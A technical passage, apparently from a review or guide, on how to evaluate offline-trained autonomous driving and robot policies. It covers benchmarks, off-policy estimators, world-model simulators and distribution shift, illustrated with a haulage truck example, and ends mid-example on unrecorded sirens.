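Selim and colleagues trained ICDP on about 741,000 short segments of nuPlan's city driving, each with a 3.2-second path. They compared it with behaviour cloning and with offline reinforcement learning without the interaction penalty. All three methods used the same data and the same type of network. The table shows their average closed-loop scores out of 100, with replayed traffic and with traffic that reacts.

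| Scenes | Traffic | Behaviour cloning | Offline learning | ICDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Val14 | Replayed | 89.8 ± 1.2 | 89.4 ± 1.7 | 91.3 ± 1.9 |
| Val14 | Reactive | 82.4 ± 1.1 | 83.4 ± 2.1 | 84.3 ± 2.0 |
| Hard | Replayed | 78.42 ± 0.69 | 78.75 ± 0.75 | 78.34 ± 1.03 |
| Hard | Reactive | 68.21 ± 0.95 | 70.07 ± 1.08 | 72.87 ± 2.01 |
| Random | Replayed | 91.98 ± 0.62 | 90.74 ± 0.70 | 93.33 ± 0.85 |
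| Random | Reactive | 82.71 ± 0.53 | 83.02 ± 1.08 | 86.34 ± 1.18 |

The gains are largest in reactive traffic on the hard and random scenes, where an interaction penalty should help most. There is no gain on the hard scenes with replayed traffic. The spreads are standard deviations over ten versions of the policy saved every 2,000 updates in one training run. They show how much the score fluctuates during training, but a second run from a different random start could differ by more.

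The choice of settings also favors ICDP. Selim and colleagues compared penalty weights, and the number of surrounding vehicles to consider, by their average score on the hard and random scenes, then reported results on the same scenes. On the Val14 scenes, which weren't part of that average, ICDP leads plain offline learning by 1.9 points among replayed cars and 0.9 among reactive ones, no more than its spread. Their comparison with earlier planners also leaves out CaRL's policy, which scored 90.6 among reactive cars on Val14.

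On InterPlan, a benchmark of difficult interactions, ICDP scored 62.7 overall, slightly above the 61.8 of the best earlier planner in the comparison. It did better than that planner in heavy traffic and with jaywalking pedestrians, but worse in scenes where the car has to nudge around an obstacle, scoring 51.8 compared with 73.0. This may be because drivers seldom steer around obstacles, so the penalties discourage it even when it is necessary, but Selim and colleagues don't test this.

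Selim and colleagues also ran ICDP on a full-size autonomous truck on a snow-covered test track. The truck followed another vehicle, drove while a vehicle overtook it, and went round bends with no other traffic nearby. These runs show that a policy trained offline can control a heavy vehicle on snow, at least some of the time. Selim and colleagues call the evidence qualitative. They don't report the number of runs, whether a safety driver intervened, or any comparison with another policy.

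The runs also don't include an emergency stop. Following a vehicle on snow may never require more grip than the surface provides. ICDP outputs a path for the next 3.2 seconds, and another controller turns that path into steering and braking, so that controller may be part of the reason the vehicle stayed on the road.

### Robot arms

Robot arms are cheaper to test, and a failed attempt usually does little harm. *On Generalization and Benchmarking on Physical Robots* (Zhou, 2023) compared behaviour cloning with three offline reinforcement learning methods on a real Franka arm. The three were IQL and MOReL, both mentioned earlier in the discussion of penalties, and AWAC, which also limits how far the policy departs from the data. The study covered four tabletop tasks and more than 6,500 runs, which took over 800 hours of robot time and 270 hours of human labor.

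Zhou argued that the logs in simulated benchmarks are unrealistic because they often contain random movements or the attempts of half-trained policies, which would be unsafe to run on a real robot. Zhou's own logs came from safe, reasonably competent controllers, much like the truck's log.

With enough good data, some offline methods outperformed copying on some tasks. They also generally did better when a policy had to work in a region with little data or transfer to a new task. Data from other tasks could help if it overlapped with the target task, and sometimes produced a better policy than the target task's data alone. These results are encouraging because they come from real hardware and realistic logs, and they show that copying is not always the better choice when the demonstrators are competent.

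But some policies crashed the arm violently in testing, and Zhou recorded their scores as below zero. The tests of missing data were also milder than the truck's problem. In one, Zhou removed the data from the center of the arm's work area, but the policy could still draw on recordings from nearby positions. The arm's physics was also the same in the gap as around it, whereas a truck handles differently on ice.

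The comparison also depended on live testing. Zhou trained and tested four methods on four tasks, each in four versions, for a total of 64 combinations. The versions differed in whether the input included velocity and whether actions were expressed as absolute positions or as changes in position. Copying and offline reinforcement learning worked best with different types of action. A company limited to the log would have had to guess which type to use, and a wrong guess could have reversed the ranking.

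### Tuning without live trials

These studies show that a policy trained only on logs may still have settings chosen through live runs. This hidden tuning causes two problems. The first is danger, because someone has to run the bad versions to find out that they are bad.

The second is an inflated score. Suppose the haulage company has 20 versions of a policy for a warehouse robot arm, and each succeeds half the time. If engineers try each version 12 times, there is about a 78% chance that at least one will succeed 9 times or more. Reporting that version's score would make its success rate look like at least 75% instead of 50%. Fresh runs of the chosen version would correct the score, but the engineers would already have taken the risk of testing the other 19.

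Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2021) tried to tune policies without live runs in *A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning*. In offline reinforcement learning, held-out records don't show how well a new policy would perform, so engineers can't stop training when held-out error starts to rise, as they can with an image classifier. The workflow instead uses numbers that CQL produces during training.

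During CQL training, the average Q-value of the recorded actions normally rises at first. If training continues too long, CQL can push the values of unrecorded actions so low that the recorded ones have the highest values almost everywhere. The policy then returns to copying the log, and the average Q-value starts to fall. Engineers should therefore keep the version from around the peak and, if they train again, restrict the network so that it can't fit the log so closely.

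The other warning sign is a Q-function that fits its training targets badly. In a simulated task with 10 or more types of object, its error was between 1 and 2 per step. Over 30 steps, that could add up to an error of 30 to 60 in a Q-value, although the true values can differ by at most 30. If a more powerful network reduces the error, the original one was too weak.

Kumar and colleagues tested this advice on two real arms. One, a Sawyer arm, had to put a lid on a pot and open a drawer, with 100 recorded runs for each task. The policy trained with standard CQL failed all 12 attempts at each task. The fitting error was large and the average Q-value didn't fall, so they replaced the policy's three-layer image network with a nine-layer one. The new policy put the lid on in 9 of 12 attempts and opened the drawer in 8 of 12.

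On the second arm, a WidowX, the average Q-value rose and then fell. The workflow selected a version that picked up and placed an object in 7 of 9 attempts. To check the choice, Kumar and colleagues then ran three later versions, which succeeded 4, 4 and 2 times out of 9. With a restriction on the network, the corresponding four versions succeeded 3, 8, 7 and 7 times.

The improvement on the Sawyer arm is too large to be chance. The evidence for picking the right WidowX version is weaker, since two equally good policies would differ by as much as 7 versus 4 successes in 9 trials about a third of the time. Kumar and colleagues also took the value of CQL's main setting, the weight α, from earlier work, so these robot tests don't show whether the workflow could have found that value. They give rules for adjusting α but tested them only in simulation.

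A world model's prediction error on held-out data can be a misleading guide to whether policies trained in it will work. Singh made 18 slightly retrained copies of the ETH team's released world model, using data from the physics simulation in which the policies would later run. All 18 predicted that simulation better than the original did, both one step and eight steps ahead, but policies trained in 13 of them failed to walk properly. The three copies with the lowest one-step error were all among those 13, as were the three with the lowest eight-step error.

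In a more successful check, Singh took a policy already known to walk and ran it inside each world model, measuring how well it followed commands and how much the five networks disagreed. Both measures ranked the original model and its copies in a similar order to how well their policies walked, with a rank correlation of 0.79 for following commands and 0.84 for disagreement. But all the models had the same origin, so the check may only detect how far each copy had moved from the original. It was also not one of the planned main comparisons, which were inconclusive.

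The haulage company could try something similar, but it would first need a controller that already drives the truck well. Its drivers' recorded commands can't serve as that controller, because they don't change when the simulated truck drifts off course. Neither this check nor the signals from CQL would show how a policy behaves on ice, because both measure how well training works on the situations in the log.

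Zhou describes another arrangement, in which researchers train policies on a common dataset and send them to a laboratory that runs them on shared robots. The tasks are scooping and pouring, and all the policies did worse when objects were in places missing from the training data. This arrangement makes live tests visible and comparable, but the policies are still tested live, and researchers can submit one version after another. Scores calculated from the data predicted results on the robot imperfectly, but Zhou considers them useful for catching obvious mistakes between submissions.

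### What a few runs can show about safety

Small experiments are good for finding failures. A single violent crash proves that a method can cause one, and a robot's repeated falls at λ = 0.2 show that the penalty is too weak. Small experiments can also establish large differences, such as 0 versus 9 successes out of 12.

A few test runs are weak evidence that accidents are rare. If a policy completes 12 runs without an accident, its true accident rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. After 80 such runs, the upper limit is 3.7%. To show that a truck has an accident on fewer than one trip in 100,000, a company would need about 300,000 accident-free trips. These figures hold only if the runs are independent and resemble normal service. Twelve runs on one afternoon, with the same load on the same surface, are weaker evidence than 12 runs spread over a winter.

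Researchers also choose conditions in which failure is unlikely or would do little harm. The controller that recorded ANYmal's data stayed inside a boundary, the robot arms worked at a table, and ICDP drove its truck on a test track. These precautions are sensible, but they remove many of the situations in which a vehicle could kill someone. A low accident rate on the track therefore doesn't show that the rate would be low on a motorway.

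The choice of score also affects how policies rank. In one of Singh's comparisons, policies trained in two badly damaged world models stood still and so never fell. On the training program's reward, they ranked third and fourth of nine, ahead of policies that attempted to walk. Singh then introduced a score that gives almost no credit for standing still. A truck that stays in the depot likewise has no accidents, so a useful test has to measure accidents and progress separately.

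The company could run live trials of the emergency stop on an iced test track, with a foam target where the queue would be. The truck would approach at motorway speed with a safety driver in the cab. A failure would damage little more than the target if the track had enough room for a skid. Even if the truck stopped in time in all 30 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. That result would apply only to the speed, load, tyres and ice used that day.

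## Predicting performance before the policy takes control

Track trials cost money and require someone in the cab. While its own drivers are still in control, the haulage company would therefore like to estimate how well a new policy will drive. The cheapest evidence is the log it already has.

### Reweighting recorded drives

The simplest method of off-policy evaluation gives each recorded drive a weight that depends on how likely the new policy would have been to drive that way. Let β(a | s) be the probability that the drivers take action a in state s, π(a | s) the probability that the new policy takes it, and Rᵢ the return of recorded drive i. With n drives, the estimate is:

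estimated return = (1/n) × Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ, where wᵢ is the product of π(aₜ | sₜ)/β(aₜ | sₜ) over all steps t of drive i

A logged drive counts double if the new policy would produce it twice as often as the drivers did. The truck and the traffic respond to an action the same way whoever chose it, so their contribution to a drive's probability cancels out of the ratio, and the engineers don't need a model of tyres or traffic. They do have to estimate β, the drivers' probability of choosing each action in a given situation, from the log. The drivers must also have had some chance of taking every action that the new policy might take.

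Very few logged episodes keep any weight in the estimate. Suppose the truck chooses among a few distinct actions, and the new policy always picks the same one in a given state. Its choice matches the recorded action with probability 0.9 at each step, independently of the other steps. A single mismatch reduces the whole episode's weight to 0. The chance that a 100-step episode matches throughout is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. At ten decisions a second, such an episode lasts ten seconds. A log of 2,000 hours contains 720,000 of them, so only about 19 would contribute to the estimate. For one-minute episodes, the chance of a full match is below 1 in 10²⁷.

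Engineers can reduce the variance by weighting each reward only by the actions that led up to it, or by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of n. Dividing by the sum keeps the estimate between the lowest and highest recorded returns but introduces some bias. Neither change helps estimate the risk of accidents. The truck's log contains no crashes, so the estimated crash rate is 0 for every policy the method can evaluate, including reckless ones.

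### Estimating the value of a fixed policy

Fitted Q evaluation works like fitted Q iteration, except that each round adds the Q-value of the action the new policy would take next, instead of the highest Q-value available:

target = r + γ × Q(s′, π(s′))

After enough rounds, the policy's estimated return is the average Q-value of its actions at the start of a drive. No recorded drive has to match the policy from beginning to end. In the roundabout example, this method could estimate the return of a policy that combines one driver's smooth approach with the other's good exit, although neither driver did both.

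Fitted Q evaluation still needs the log to cover individual states and actions, though not whole drives. It also relies on completeness, which means the network must be able to fit the targets of every round. If the policy prefers an action that the log lacks, the network still returns an estimate by extrapolating. Reweighting makes this gap visible, because few recorded drives keep their weight. Neither method reveals problems on ice, because both evaluate drives that start on the recorded dry roads.

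A doubly robust estimate combines the two methods. For a decision with a single step, each record contributes:

V̂(s) + [π(a | s)/β(a | s)] × (r − Q̂(s, a))

Here Q̂ is the fitted Q-value, and V̂(s) is its average over the actions that the new policy would take. The rest of the formula uses the recorded outcome to correct Q̂. Suppose drivers at a junction brake gently 80% of the time and hard 20% of the time, and the new policy always brakes hard. Q̂ for hard braking is 6, but the true value is 4. The estimate for every record starts at V̂(s) = 6. Records of gentle braking have weight 0 and add nothing, while records of hard braking have weight 5 and add 5 × (4 − 6) = −10. The correction averages −2 over all records, which brings the estimate to 4.

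The estimate is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either β or Q̂ is right. For a whole drive, the engineers work backwards from the last step, replacing r with r plus γ times the estimate for the next step. The weights again multiply together along the drive, but they scale only the errors in Q̂, so an accurate Q̂ keeps the variance down. The method still works only if the drivers sometimes did what the policy does. If nobody ever braked hard at the junction, no record can correct the 6.

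### Resemblance to the drivers

Developers of driving systems more often rely on a policy's error in open-loop tests. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) tested how well this error predicts driving performance. They trained varied networks to steer a car in the CARLA simulator, measured each network's error on recorded driving, and then let it drive. Two networks with the same error could differ dramatically in how well they drove, and a network with a very low error could still drive catastrophically.

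An average error doesn't show whether the errors cancel. Suppose two policies have the same average error because each always points the truck half a degree away from the drivers' line. One alternates between left and right and stays near the middle of the lane. The other always points left, and after 100 metres the truck is 87 centimetres off course, enough to put a 2.5-metre-wide truck over the edge of a 3.5-metre lane.

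Codevilla and colleagues therefore tried alternatives to squared error, including one that multiplies each steering error by the car's speed and sums the results over several steps, so that opposite errors cancel. The best alternatives correlated with driving quality more than 60% better than squared error did. The error on images from cameras facing 30 degrees to either side also predicted driving quality better than the error on the forward camera alone, perhaps because those images resemble the view from a car that has drifted off course. The networks controlled only the steering, so the experiment doesn't cover misjudged braking.

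Later results agree. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2023 analysis by Dauner and others, which found no meaningful correlation between a path's distance from the human driver's path and closed-loop driving quality. In the 2023 nuPlan competition, the best entry in the open-loop test drove poorly in closed loop. Other researchers matched the best open-loop scores on a popular dataset with a small network that received only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no information about the road or the traffic.

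Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with published scores for seven newer driving systems. They report a rank correlation of −0.36 between path error and closed-loop score, where −1 means that a smaller error always goes with better driving. The correlation calculated from the scores they list is −0.14, but with only seven systems, neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero.

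### Better open-loop scores

The benchmark NAVSIM checks the policy's planned path for the next four seconds for at-fault collisions and for leaving the road, rather than measuring its distance from the human path. It multiplies the results of those checks by a weighted average of progress, comfort and time to collision. For eight systems, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between this score and closed-loop driving on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in CARLA. The two tests ranked 3 of the 28 possible pairs of systems in opposite order.

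SafeDrive was involved in two of those three reversals. It had the best collision score of the eight systems and ranked third on NAVSIM, but only fifth in closed-loop testing. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation is doubtful because they say the version of Bench2Drive used for these scores reports slow driving separately.

The parts of the NAVSIM score matter more for safety than the total. Progress alone had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the closed-loop score, but the collision check had only 0.45. All eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100 on the collision check, so it barely distinguishes them. The closed-loop score is the share of the route completed multiplied by penalties, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle, so it isn't a crash rate. The correlation of 0.90 therefore applies to overall driving quality in a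 simulator and doesn't show how well NAVSIM predicts collisions on a road.

Open-loop scores are more useful for comparing similar policies. According to Wang and colleagues, researchers at Waymo found that open-loop error and closed-loop failures fell together in a regular way as they trained one family of networks with more data and computing power. The relationship did not hold across different designs. Open-loop scores therefore help a company more when it is choosing among versions of one network than when it is choosing between suppliers.

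A survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), adds two causes of disagreement. Open-loop scores often penalise reasonable alternatives, such as waiting behind a tractor that the driver overtook. They also leave out the controller that turns a planned path into steering and braking. The survey recommends testing both on real logs and in a closed-loop simulation with traffic that reacts.

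### What replayed traffic gets wrong

NAVSIM replays recorded traffic, which causes unrealistic rear-end collisions. Replay can also make a policy look safer than it is, because the recorded vehicles were responding to the recorded driver. Suppose the recorded driver signalled for several seconds until a car dropped back, then pulled out. A policy that pulls out at the same moment without signalling has the same gap in the replay, but on a real road the car might not have dropped back.

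Log replay becomes less relevant the further the policy departs from what the driver did. Testing only a four-second path limits this departure but misses mistakes that build up slowly. Replay is better evidence of a fault than of safety. If the policy hits a parked car or leaves the road, it has a fault that no reaction from other drivers would have prevented. A thousand replayed drives without a collision are weaker evidence that the policy is safe, because the recorded traffic may have been making room for the original driver.

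### Google DeepMind's Veo study

A world model can generate the sensor images that would follow from a policy's actions, so engineers can run a closed-loop test without modelling every object by hand. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, built such a test for robot arms at Google DeepMind. They further trained Veo 2, a model that generates video from text, on robot recordings. The resulting model takes the current camera images and a sequence of future robot poses, and generates the expected views from four cameras at once. The policy receives these images and chooses its next movements, which go back into the model.

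The team tested eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on a two-armed robot. The five tasks included putting grapes into a compartment of a box and a snack bar into the pocket of a lunch bag. The team varied the object positions, backgrounds and wording of the instructions, including typos and other languages, to produce 80 combinations of scene and instruction. People judged whether each eight-second simulated attempt succeeded. For comparison, the team ran more than 1,600 trials on real robots over the whole study.

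The simulator ranked the eight policies accurately, and its predicted success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real ones but were lower. A company could use these results to decide which policy to try first, but not to state how often it will succeed.

Choromanski and colleagues also tested scenes unlike those in the policies' training data. An image-editing model added a coloured cloth as a new background, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up. The team then recreated the edited scenes with real objects. For the policy that had done best in ordinary scenes, the simulator correctly predicted that the soft toys would reduce the success rate least, the new background more, and the unfamiliar object most. The predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86, though across only a handful of conditions.

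The videos also showed why the policy failed with new objects. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a familiar banana instead. When the team compared five versions of the policy, the predictions were most useful for changed backgrounds and added toys. All five did badly with unfamiliar objects, which made the versions hard to rank.

To look for dangerous behaviour, the team generated hazardous scenes in which the robot needed both the picture and the instruction to determine the safe action. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and shut a laptop on a pair of scissors when told to close it. The team set up both scenes with props and saw the same unsafe behaviour on the real robot.

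These reproductions are good evidence that a simulator can find real hazards before anyone gets hurt. However, Choromanski and colleagues present examples and don't report how many predicted hazards were false or how many real ones the simulator missed.

They also report that the model has trouble with contact, especially with small objects, and in one video a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another. Their system cannot yet generate consistent video from several cameras for a minute or more. People had to score every video, which limits how many runs a team can evaluate. Eight seconds is enough for a truck to begin an emergency stop on ice, but at 25 metres per second and with a friction coefficient of 0.1, stopping takes about 25 seconds.

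### Robot world models in 2026

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest correlation among the newer studies, 0.983 between predicted and real success rates, with an average error of 2.41 percentage points. However, its test required the real runs first. Six robot policies were each evaluated in the same 90 real sessions. For each session, the study's world model, HF-WM, received the first image and the full sequence of the policy's actions, then generated the video. The AI model GPT-5 judged whether the attempt succeeded.

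However, the policies never reacted to the generated images. A recorded sequence of actions can reveal the outcome, because a robot that misses an object may go back and try again. Predicting the outcome from such a sequence is therefore easier than predicting how a policy will behave when its own mistakes change what it sees. The prediction also can't replace a live trial if the actions were recorded in one.

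Jain, Wu and colleagues also replayed actions from real runs in *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026). They compared a base policy with an improved version of it on five tasks, with 20 real trials per task. World models trained only on a public dataset underestimated success and had particular trouble with a task of pouring coffee beans. After the team trained WEAVER further on 50 runs of the base policy per task, the correlation between its predictions and real success reached 0.870. This result is for a world model already adapted to the robot, the tasks and one of the two policies being tested.

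*PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) ran a more demanding test, in which 18 policies reacted to the generated images. Each policy made 20 real attempts and 50 simulated ones, and the correlation between real and simulated results was 0.877. The training data came from a robot that played with objects unsupervised for up to eight hours at a time, while an AI model suggested things to try. The 30 hours of recordings included many slips, collisions and missed grasps.

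World models trained on people's demonstrations did worse. Their most common error was to show a failed attempt as a success, which Yin and colleagues call "hallucinated success". Singh found a similar error with walking robots, where world models trained on a recording without falls rarely predicted one. The truck's log also consists of demonstrations, and nobody can let a truck try actions freely on a motorway to collect other data.

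In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this bias without recording new failures. They altered recorded movements so that the gripper might miss, used the world model to generate video of the result, and trained it to avoid visible defects, such as an object rising when nothing is holding it. A second model learned to recognise such defects from thousands of videos in which people had labelled them. In 160 test cases with altered movements, the share of videos with a faulty interaction fell from 48.12% to 6.25%.

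Li and colleagues then used DreamTrue to predict the outcomes of 240 action sequences from four policies. Its predicted success rates were off by an average of 7.08 percentage points, compared with 12.92 for a baseline that tended to show failed grasps as successes. Based on a line fitted to the baseline's results, a policy that never succeeded would appear to succeed about 9% of the time. The predictions were checked against a physics simulator, so the result doesn't show how well DreamTrue predicts the performance of real robots.

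The training signal also rewards videos that look plausible, and Li and colleagues warn that a plausible video can be physically wrong. A truck braking from 25 metres per second can look natural whether it stops in 50 metres or 320 metres, but the correct distance depends on the road's grip.

| World model | Policies | Source of the actions | Reference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo | 8 | Policy reacting to generated images | Real robot | Strong |
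| HF-WM | 6 | Recorded runs | Real robot | 0.983 |
| PlayWorld | 18 | Policy reacting to generated images | Real robot | 0.877 |
| WEAVER | 2, on five tasks | Recorded runs | Real robot | 0.870 |
| DreamTrue | 4, on three tasks | Recorded runs | Physics simulator | 0.937 (ranks) |

The correlations in the table don't show which world model is best, because the policies, tasks and tests differ. The samples are also small. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.85 to 1.00 for HF-WM and 0.70 to 0.95 for PlayWorld.

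*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven world models on common tasks. It joined 324,000 short pieces of simulated operation, 20 to 30 at a time, into complete attempts, which people scored against the real outcome. The best evaluators were the models that still followed the robot's actions faithfully late in an attempt, rather than those with the most realistic images. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (Scardecchia and Yang, 2026) changed how a model compresses images before predicting the next ones, which raised the model's correlation with real policy results by up to 0.45 for the same training budget. Because design choices can change results this much, a good result for one world model is weak evidence about another.

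### From a ranking to a failure rate

Correlation doesn't change if every prediction is wrong by the same factor. Suppose three versions of the truck's policy crash on 1, 2 and 4 trips in 10,000, and a simulator predicts 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The ranking is right and the correlation is 1, but the simulator understates every crash rate tenfold. A fixed safety margin wouldn't correct this, because the direction of the error varies between models. Veo and the first version of WEAVER underestimated success, while the models that show failed grasps as successes overestimate it.

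HF-WM's predictions of absolute success rates are off by 2.41 points on average. An error of that size hardly matters for a robot arm that fails half the time, but for the truck it would amount to 241 trips in 10,000. The measured real success rates are also uncertain. With 20 attempts at a task with a 50% success rate, the standard error is 11 points, and with 90 it is still 5.

Yin and colleagues deliberately built policies with very different success rates, which makes them easier to rank. The truck's candidate policies, however, would nearly all complete nearly every trip, and would differ mainly in rare events that a few dozen runs are unlikely to include.

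A simulator's predictions can also be wrong for a policy that differs from those used to validate it. The eight policies in the Veo study were versions of a single model. If the haulage company validated a world model using versions of its policy that all kept a two-second gap, the result wouldn't show whether the world model's predictions hold for a version that keeps a half-second gap.

The risk is greatest when engineers train the policy in the same world model they use to evaluate it. Yin and colleagues did this with a world model trained only on demonstrations. The policy learned to exploit the model's errors, and its success rate on the real robot fell. Picking the highest scorer from many versions of a policy has a similar effect, because that version may rank first due to an error in the simulator.

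### Adding a few real runs

Engineers can use a small number of real runs to measure the simulator's error and correct for it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. The engineers run the policy on the real machine n times, simulate the same n situations, and simulate N further situations of the same kind. The basic estimate is:

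estimated success = average success in the N simulated runs + average of (real − simulated success) in the n pairs

Suppose a robot arm succeeds in 80 of 100 real attempts. These attempts alone give a 95% confidence interval of about ±7.8 percentage points. Engineers then simulate the same 100 attempts, and the outcomes differ in 10. Only the real attempt succeeds in 7 of these, and only the simulated one in 3, so the correction to the simulated success rate is +4 points. If 10,000 further simulated attempts succeed 76% of the time, the corrected estimate is 80%, with an interval of about ±6.2 points. Without the simulator, an interval that narrow would require about 160 real attempts.

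Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 pairs, so more simulation would barely reduce it. A poor simulator can widen the interval. If the outcomes differed in 30 of the 100 pairs, with the same average correction, the interval would be about ±10.7 points. The engineers can avoid this widening by giving the simulated results less weight.

The method doesn't require an accurate simulator, but the real runs have to be a random sample of the situations the estimate covers. They also have to be runs of the new policy, so they are live trials. The method reduces the number of live trials the company needs but can't eliminate them.

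Simulation saves almost no real runs when the failures are rare. Suppose all 100 pairs succeed both in simulation and in reality. A type of crash that the simulator never reproduces could still happen on up to 3% of real runs, at 95% confidence, and a million more simulated runs wouldn't lower that figure. The correction also applies only to the conditions in which the engineers measured it. If they ran every pair on dry asphalt, it wouldn't fix the simulator's error in stopping distances on ice.

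## Tests with changed sensors and missing information

A policy trained on the truck's log can fail in service because the log differs from the world in one of three ways. The sensors may give different readings of the same scene because a garage has moved a camera, dirt covers a lens, the company has fitted a new lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances), or night has fallen. The truck or the road may respond differently to the same command because of ice, a heavier load or worn brakes. Or the log may be missing something that influenced the drivers, such as a siren they heard or a police officer's gesture that the camera missed. New recordings can cover a moved camera or an icy road, but more drives with the same equipment will not record the siren.

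### Changed sensors

Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, trained camera-based driving policies and tested them in closed loop in VISTA, a simulator built from recorded drives. They changed features of the surroundings one at a time and in combination. Switching from country roads to a city and switching from day to night each cut the success rate by about 31% on average, and rain cut it by about 7%. The effects of combined changes don't add up. Driving in a city at night cut the success rate by 29%, slightly less than either change alone, but switching from spring to summer and from day to night together cut it by 81%.

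Pretrained vision models made policies much more successful in unfamiliar conditions. A policy that learned from raw images averaged 57% success, compared with 88.5% for one that used features from BLIP-2, a large pretrained model of images and text. But BLIP-2 takes about 2.4 seconds per decision, and a truck moving at 25 metres per second travels 59 metres in that time. With CLIP, another pretrained model, the policy reached 86.4% and took less than a tenth of a second per decision.

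The BLIP-2 policy also succeeded in 99% of runs in winter snow after training only on dry summer days. This isn't evidence that the policy is safe on ice, because Mallak and Maalouf discuss weather mainly as a change in appearance. Their runs also last under seven seconds, while the truck would need about 25 seconds to stop on ice.

Moving the cameras can reduce a planner's performance more than changing the weather. In *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors*, Hashimoto, Goto and colleagues (2026) compared eight planners in an open-loop test on recorded city drives. They regenerated the images to simulate tilted or moved cameras. The table shows results for four of the planners before and after a simulated camera shift of one metre along the length of the car.

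| Planner | Path error before | Path error after | Collisions before | Collisions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World4Drive | 0.48 m | 7.10 m | 0.26% | 6.40% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.57 m | 1.57 m | 0.08% | 0.41% |
| VR-Drive | 0.60 m | 0.72 m | 0.06% | 0.13% |
| AD-MLP (uses no images) | 0.29 m | 0.29 m | 0.19% | 0.19% |

VR-Drive performed best among the camera-based planners because its training included artificial views from other camera positions. AD-MLP had the smallest path error of all the planners even though it receives no visual input about the road, which is another reason to distrust open-loop scores.

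Hashimoto and colleagues also built an improved version of World4Drive, but its error after the shift was still 6.61 metres. The planner uses each camera's position to calculate where objects are. When the researchers gave it the cameras' old positions, which were now incorrect, the error fell to 0.51 metres. The planner had learned from a single camera layout and couldn't use correct coordinates from another. A haulage company that remounts a camera therefore can't assume that entering the new position into the software is enough.

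A navigation robot had a similar problem in *Compact Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments via On-Policy Training and Route-Bearing Output* (2026). Its policy trained on cameras with fields of view from 80 to 100 degrees and received a description of the camera in use. With a 120-degree camera, it succeeded in 14.7% of runs, 23% of its normal rate.

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tests robot-arm policies by making seven kinds of change to simulated tabletop tasks. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a policy called ABot-M0 completed 96.75% of the standard tasks and 80.03% of the altered ones. Its success rate was 94.92% with new lighting, but only 65.67% with a moved camera and 60.77% when the arm started in a different position. The policy in *ΔWAM* (2026) completed 98.2% of standard tasks and 60.9% of those with moved cameras. Some policies handle moved cameras much better, and the one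 in *E0.5* (2026) completed 84.37% of these tasks. A high score on standard tasks is therefore a poor predictor of how well a policy will perform with a moved camera.

### Changed vehicles and roads

In *MVAdapt*, Oh and Park (2026) tested a driving policy called TransFuser++ in different vehicles in the CARLA simulator. On a driving score calculated much like Bench2Drive's, the policy got 80.27 out of 100 in the saloon car it had learned to drive, but averaged 19.31 across 27 vehicles. It steered and braked as if every vehicle had the saloon's size and weight.

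Oh and Park's own method adds the vehicle's mass, dimensions, engine and gears to the policy's input. After training on all 27 vehicles, it averaged 78.21 on them and 63.02 on 31 new ones. On a large truck excluded from training, it completed every route but scored only 30.37. Each collision with another vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6, so 30.37 is equivalent to between two and three collisions per route. Further training on 37,000 frames of that truck's driving raised the score to 61.90, equivalent to about one collision per route.

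The haulage company can weigh a truck before it leaves the depot, but it can't look up the grip of the road ahead. *SceneFactory* (2026) tested in simulation how changes in grip affect two driving policies. One had trained only on dry roads, while the other had spent 10% of its training on wet roads and received information about the weather. On a moderately wet road, both succeeded about 78% of the time, but the dry-trained policy got into situations that required harder braking. The highest deceleration a vehicle needed to avoid a crash averaged 58.7 m/s² with this policy and 27.8 m/s² with the other.

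Tyres on that surface can slow a vehicle at only about 8 m/s², so both averages include vehicles that delayed braking far too long. The crash rates were nearly equal, at 6.3% and 5.9%, so the evidence for a safety benefit is weak. The road was also much less slippery than ice, with a friction coefficient of 0.86 compared with 0.1 in the truck's example.

A policy may also detect ice too late to respond to it. In *Policy Library CBF* (2026), a simulated car detects a patch of black ice, with a friction coefficient of 0.25, only when it drives onto the patch. Stopping from 25 metres per second under full braking takes about 32 metres at a coefficient of 1 and 127 metres at 0.25. A car that relied on stopping within 50 metres can no longer do so once it reaches the ice.

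### What the drivers heard

Suppose a larger fleet's log contains 10,000 approaches to a blind junction. On 1,000 of them, the driver heard an ambulance's siren, but the trucks had no microphones to record it.

| Siren | Driver's action | Approaches | Collisions | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heard | Braked | 900 | 18 | 2% |
| Heard | Kept going | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| None | Braked | 100 | 0 | 0% |
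| None | Kept going | 8,900 | 0 | 0% |
| Missing from log | Braked | 1,000 | 18 | 1.8% |
| Missing from log | Kept going | 9,000 | 10 | 0.11% |

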